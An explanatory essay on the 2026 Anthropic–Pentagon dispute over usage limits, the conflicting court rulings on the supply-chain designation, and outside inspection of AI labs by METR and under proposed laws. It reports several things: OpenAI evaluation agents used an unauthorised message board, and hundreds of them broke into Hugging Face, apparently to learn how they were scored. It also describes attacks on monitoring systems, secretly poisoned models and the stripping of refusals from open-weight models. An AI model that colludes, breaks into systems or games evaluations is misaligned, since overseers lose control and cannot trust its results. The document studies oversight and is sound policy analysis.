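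In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Better models might remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

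On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

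Anthropic refused on 26 February. It had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

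Michael had also written the memo justifying the designation, partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record connect this questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use of Claude.

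Michael later added that in December Anthropic had proposed having officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to reject the idea, since an officer in combat can't wait for a company to respond.

### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

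A limit trained into the model works differently, because the model declines the request whether or not anyone at the company knows about it. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which has fewer safeguards than the commercial version. Anthropic's software can detect harmful activity on the commercial version and sometimes intervene, but on Claude Gov it can only record a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon also allowed work that the commercial policy restricted, including offensive cyber operations.

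The California court doesn't list what Claude Gov has been trained to refuse, but it does describe refusals by the commercial model. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, which resembles a domain exemption. Neither this episode nor the description of Claude Gov shows that the government has a helpful-only model.

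An "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't produce a helpful-only model, because it changes what the customer may ask for but not how the model is trained. A helpful-only model sold under a strict contract would still carry out an order that the contract forbids. The terms Anthropic was defending would therefore not be enough to make AI refuse orders as a human soldier might.

### Two designations and two rulings

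Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws with different definitions, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 defence law (section 3252) | 2018 procurement law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
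| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2-1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and in August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited its hostility in the press as a reason for the higher risk. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage or subversion under the 2010 law.

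The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access, so it argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to deploy it. Such tests can miss a secret loyalty, but that is true for every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

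The appeals judges reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In his reading, a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He considered it irrelevant that Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model, since the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever.

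Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, so the two rulings conflict more over the government's motive than over the meaning of the statutes.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", which suggests that Congress meant deliberate deception and not "honest and upfront" restrictions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

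The majority's reading could also apply to other developers, because they too train their models to refuse some requests. An agency must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the judges let Hegseth make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

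### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

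Until then, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Meanwhile, other officials have sought Anthropic's help. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos in April.

### What rival suppliers accepted

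Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. In January he had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so suppliers that have signed since then have presumably accepted that language.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the time Anthropic lost its place. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". His remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because he was writing about a rival within hours of the ban and the California ruling doesn't reproduce OpenAI's contract. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court.

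A government with several suppliers can choose the least restrictive. If each of five companies independently had an 80% chance of insisting on a limit, the chance that all five would insist would be only about 33%. Forethought recommends having several suppliers, which helps protect an army against a secret loyalty in one company's model but also makes any one company's refusal easier to get round. A government could also download an open-weight model and train away its refusals, if it accepts a somewhat weaker system.

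The designation makes refusal even less likely. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### Whether a supplier should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The underlying concern is reasonable, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company with worse motives than Anthropic's could use the same power to protect its business in a hostile country. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the technology will do.

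Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government can decline to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Elected officials could then choose their tools without forcing a company to supply them.

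The Pentagon's best reply is that its contractors also build Claude into their products, so cancelling its own contracts wouldn't remove Claude from military systems. This may justify telling contractors not to use Claude in those systems, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. The government conceded in California that he had no legal authority for that ban.

### When an order needs fewer people

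The case for some limit doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. A head of state who wants to spy on opponents has always needed many people to do the work, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. Suppose an illegal programme needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the programme needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%.

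Real people don't decide independently, and they often obey. After Trump's post, eight agencies besides the Pentagon issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most within hours, and Lin later found those orders unlawful. People are more likely to refuse an order that is plainly wrong and dangerous, as South Korean commanders did in 2024.

A model trained to refuse illegal orders could restore part of this check. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision, so they would all reflect the judgement of the company that trained it. If that judgement is wrong, all the copies may block a legitimate operation or assist an illegal one. This is a good reason to have public rules about what military AI must refuse, and outside tests of whether it does.

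### Courts, legislators and inspectors

Lin's injunction shows that a court can act within weeks, but it protected a company that knew what the government had done to it and could afford to sue. People under secret surveillance usually know too little to bring a case. Judges may also hold back in a crisis. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited the danger of managing military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither ruling decided whether any particular use of AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons would be lawful.

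Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Elected representatives would then set the limits, and the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by changing supplier. Requiring officials to inform Congress is a weaker check. The 2010 law obliged Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any, and Congress didn't ask for more. A law could make such a designation lapse unless officials send Congress the explanation.

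Legislators also need access to AI that the executive can't withdraw. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, an executive agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The agency suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform as soon as Trump gave the order, so Congress would be safer buying its AI directly.

Inspectors with security clearance could examine how agencies use AI without having to approve each operation. They could start with Claude Gov's risk scores, but would also need the prompts behind them. The inspectors would have to be independent of the officials they inspect. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk from Anthropic, but Michael made the assessment while he was negotiating with the company.

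A check on lethal force has to work before the weapon fires, because reading records afterwards is too late. The check can be a person who must approve the strike or a system that will refuse it.

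## Outside inspection of AI companies, and the bills that would require it

Most of what the public knows about the models AI companies keep for themselves comes from the companies or from outsiders they choose to let in. In 2026 several companies let in METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its investigations are the best evidence so far on whether outside inspectors can act as a check on AI companies.

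METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot studied the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes, and METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR's *Updates* page also lists a narrower three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March, in which one staff member attacked the systems that monitor the company's agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found weaknesses.

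METR mainly studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. Someone investigating whether an executive was misusing a helpful-only model would look for different things, but would need much the same access to internal models, logs and staff, and the same freedom to publish.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. It also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating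 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

For unreleased models, METR used the date most Anthropic employees got access. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Launch dates alone don't show how long a model has already been in use inside the company.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, and said it wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

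The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. After October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. On many of the tests, the best models also already answer nearly everything correctly. The public figures are therefore better evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling.

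METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more a year earlier. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

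Anthropic let METR decide its own methods and conclusions but could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster.

METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the test scores and argue about the 1.9 figure, but they can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

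Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. Their agreement is some reassurance that METR didn't misread the data, but it doesn't let anyone else test the private evidence both sides saw.

Anthropic may well be justified in withholding the redacted evidence from the public. If it has found a way to train models faster, publishing the method would speed up its rivals, including any with weaker safeguards. That reason doesn't apply to a legislative committee or a government testing body that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which Congress could do without a new law to obtain the full assessment.

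### Two versions of a risk report

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, and had access to a private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa.

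METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5% below two, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, reads the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

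METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, but it left out the doubt that would have worried readers most, and the public knows this only because an outsider had read the private version.

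On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In an earlier version, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's findings may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

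METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall danger. Anthropic still let METR back in August with more access, so public criticism doesn't always stop a company from inviting an inspector again.

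The review was also slow, appearing almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. At 1.9 times the old pace, that delay covers as much progress as about seven months did before. An inspector who has to warn people before a company uses a dangerous model would need to report much sooner, perhaps in private at first.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who was contracted to METR. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. They read thousands of logs on laptops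 OpenAI supplied.

Their report, published in August, mostly covered the week of 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the solutions to a test, The Decoder reported. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That changes what the company needs to fix, because protecting the answers better wouldn't remove that motive.

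OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except in a few places marked in the report, so readers have less to take on trust than with the Anthropic assessment. But six days isn't long to study 1,200 agents, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI defined which week counted as the incident. Investigators may miss the cause if it lies outside the dates they are given.

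Before this report came out, METR had proposed a more regular procedure in which companies would log all cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including what in the agents' training might have caused the behaviour. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations, or at least review them. Many countries already investigate aircraft accidents this way, but aircraft investigators have a legal right to examine the wreckage.

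### Access that a company can withdraw

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

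The new terms are better than those for the November assessment. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company, describes these terms. The model architecture category could still cover a lot, because evidence about how fast models are improving is often evidence about how the company builds them.

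The comparison with banks fails on the most important point, because a bank can't send its examiners away. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

The November assessment gives some support to the complaint about authority. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason, but a bank examiner who asked how much a bank was setting aside for losses could insist on an answer. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

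Other companies don't have to let in outside evaluators. Amodei called in September for every frontier developer to do so, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, supported the idea. By 19 October OpenAI had announced no comparable plan, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge lets each company choose them and decide what they see.

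METR is fairly independent financially. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. Its funders include foundations and the UK AI Security Institute, and in August it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months.

METR's staff are less separate from the industry. METR has an office in a research centre that also hosts AI company employees, and it admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably disqualify METR altogether.

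Those rules would be hard to apply strictly now, since few people can assess a frontier model and many of them know one another. More inspectors would help, but if companies choose their own, the most lenient may get the most work. A regulator or other outside body could instead assign inspectors and pay them from a fee charged to every large developer, so that they wouldn't lose work or pay for upsetting one company.

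### Inspectors with weaker AI

Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models during the November assessment. It worked from records and interviews, which were enough to study the pace of research, but its investigators did their own analysis without the tools that Anthropic's staff were using.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra gets a similar figure by another method. She treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so that

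growth in capability = growth from compute + growth from better algorithms

If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. For example, if each normally supplies half the growth, algorithmic progress has to triple. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally,

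algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays the same, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds that easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, and she estimates a speed-up of roughly tenfold. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and it depends on a factor of two that might really be 1.3.

If she is even half right, a few inspectors with ordinary tools can't keep up with a company whose researchers each work several times faster than an inspector. The company would also produce far more code, logs and experiments than anyone could review.

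Davidson's remedy is to guarantee evaluators access to the strongest models, so that they could search a company's records as quickly as the company produces them. The guarantee would have to prevent the company from withdrawing access after a bad report, and include enough inference compute to keep up with the company's output.

Evaluators need different models for different tasks. They need a helpful-only model to measure dangerous capabilities, but can use a guarded one to search records, with a domain exemption if the records include exploits or pathogen designs. Evaluators looking for a secret loyalty would do better with a rival company's model.

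Each additional user gives thieves another target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they got no sensitive information. Evaluators could work on the company's computers, as METR does at Anthropic, instead of holding a copy of the weights. But someone would then have to stop the company's leaders from reading the queries and learning what the evaluators suspect.

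### What California and the EU already require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that cover models a company hasn't released. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

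SB 53 doesn't provide for state inspectors. A developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators, but it writes the risk assessments itself, and the state receives only summaries. The two versions of Anthropic's August report show how much a careful summary can leave out. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. Because they can report without the company's invitation, this may be the law's most useful provision for internal models.

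The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits concentration risk poorly. It covers deaths, injuries and property damage when a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An executive who used an obedient model to plan a takeover would be overseeing it closely, so the plan might not meet the definition unless it involved a weapon of mass destruction.

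The EU has stronger powers over models on its market. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". They needn't do so if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This is close to Davidson's guarantee, except that it covers only models already on the market.

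The Act may not cover a model that is never released outside the company. It exempts research and development before release, and its preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear how this applies to a model used mainly to help build the next commercial one. A developer could argue that the work is internal research, and the Commission could respond that the product depends on it.

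### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
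|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | One Republican backer so far |
| Who inspects | Evaluations under the new regulator | Evaluations under the new regulator | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Internal models | Depends on whether evaluations start before release | Approval rule applies only at release | Evaluators would be well placed to see them |
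| Who can block a release | The government | The government, whose approval comes first | The government, which could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| What checks the regulator | Stronger state laws stay in force, but there are no binding federal standards | Stronger state laws stay in force | Stronger state laws stay in force |

The MONITOR Act's approval rule is the strongest protection against a dangerous public release, because the model stays off the market until officials agree. It does less to prevent concentrated access, because a developer's own staff can keep using the model while the developer waits for approval, or if it never applies. A slow regulator could even prolong the company's exclusive access, unless independent evaluators and defenders can use the model in the meantime.

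The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without setting binding federal safety standards. This flexibility may suit a field in which tests become too easy within a year. But companies can't plan to meet a standard they don't know, and courts may struggle to decide whether officials applied it fairly.

Resident evaluators, as in the SAFE AI draft, are best suited to inspecting internal models. They could do what METR did at Anthropic, but without needing the company's invitation. To look for abuse by executives, they would also need a list of every helpful-only version, the names of those who can use each one and approve its use, and logs of the users' requests. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which gives companies a reason to control their agents but protects less against a leader who intends the harm.

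Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. At twice the old pace, AI would progress as much in that time as it used to in three years. Most inspections will therefore have to be voluntary for some time, even if Congress acts quickly.

All three bills leave the Commerce Department with both the power to inspect and the power to block. The president appoints and can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, and the department restricted Fable 5 in June without publishing its evidence. Keeping stronger state laws in force helps if the federal regulator does too little, since California could still act, but it doesn't help a company that the regulator blocks for political reasons. That company would have to go to court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, and could lose months of sales before it won.

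Congress could reduce this risk by separating the two powers. Evaluators would send their findings to congressional committees as well as to the regulator, so the executive wouldn't be the only branch that knew what the strongest internal models could do. The regulator could still block a model, but only on findings that people outside the department had read.

The government also buys AI models. If the Pentagon obtained a helpful-only model, a Commerce Department evaluator might see the order in the developer's records but would have little authority to ask how the military was using it. Congress or another body the president doesn't control would have to inspect that use.
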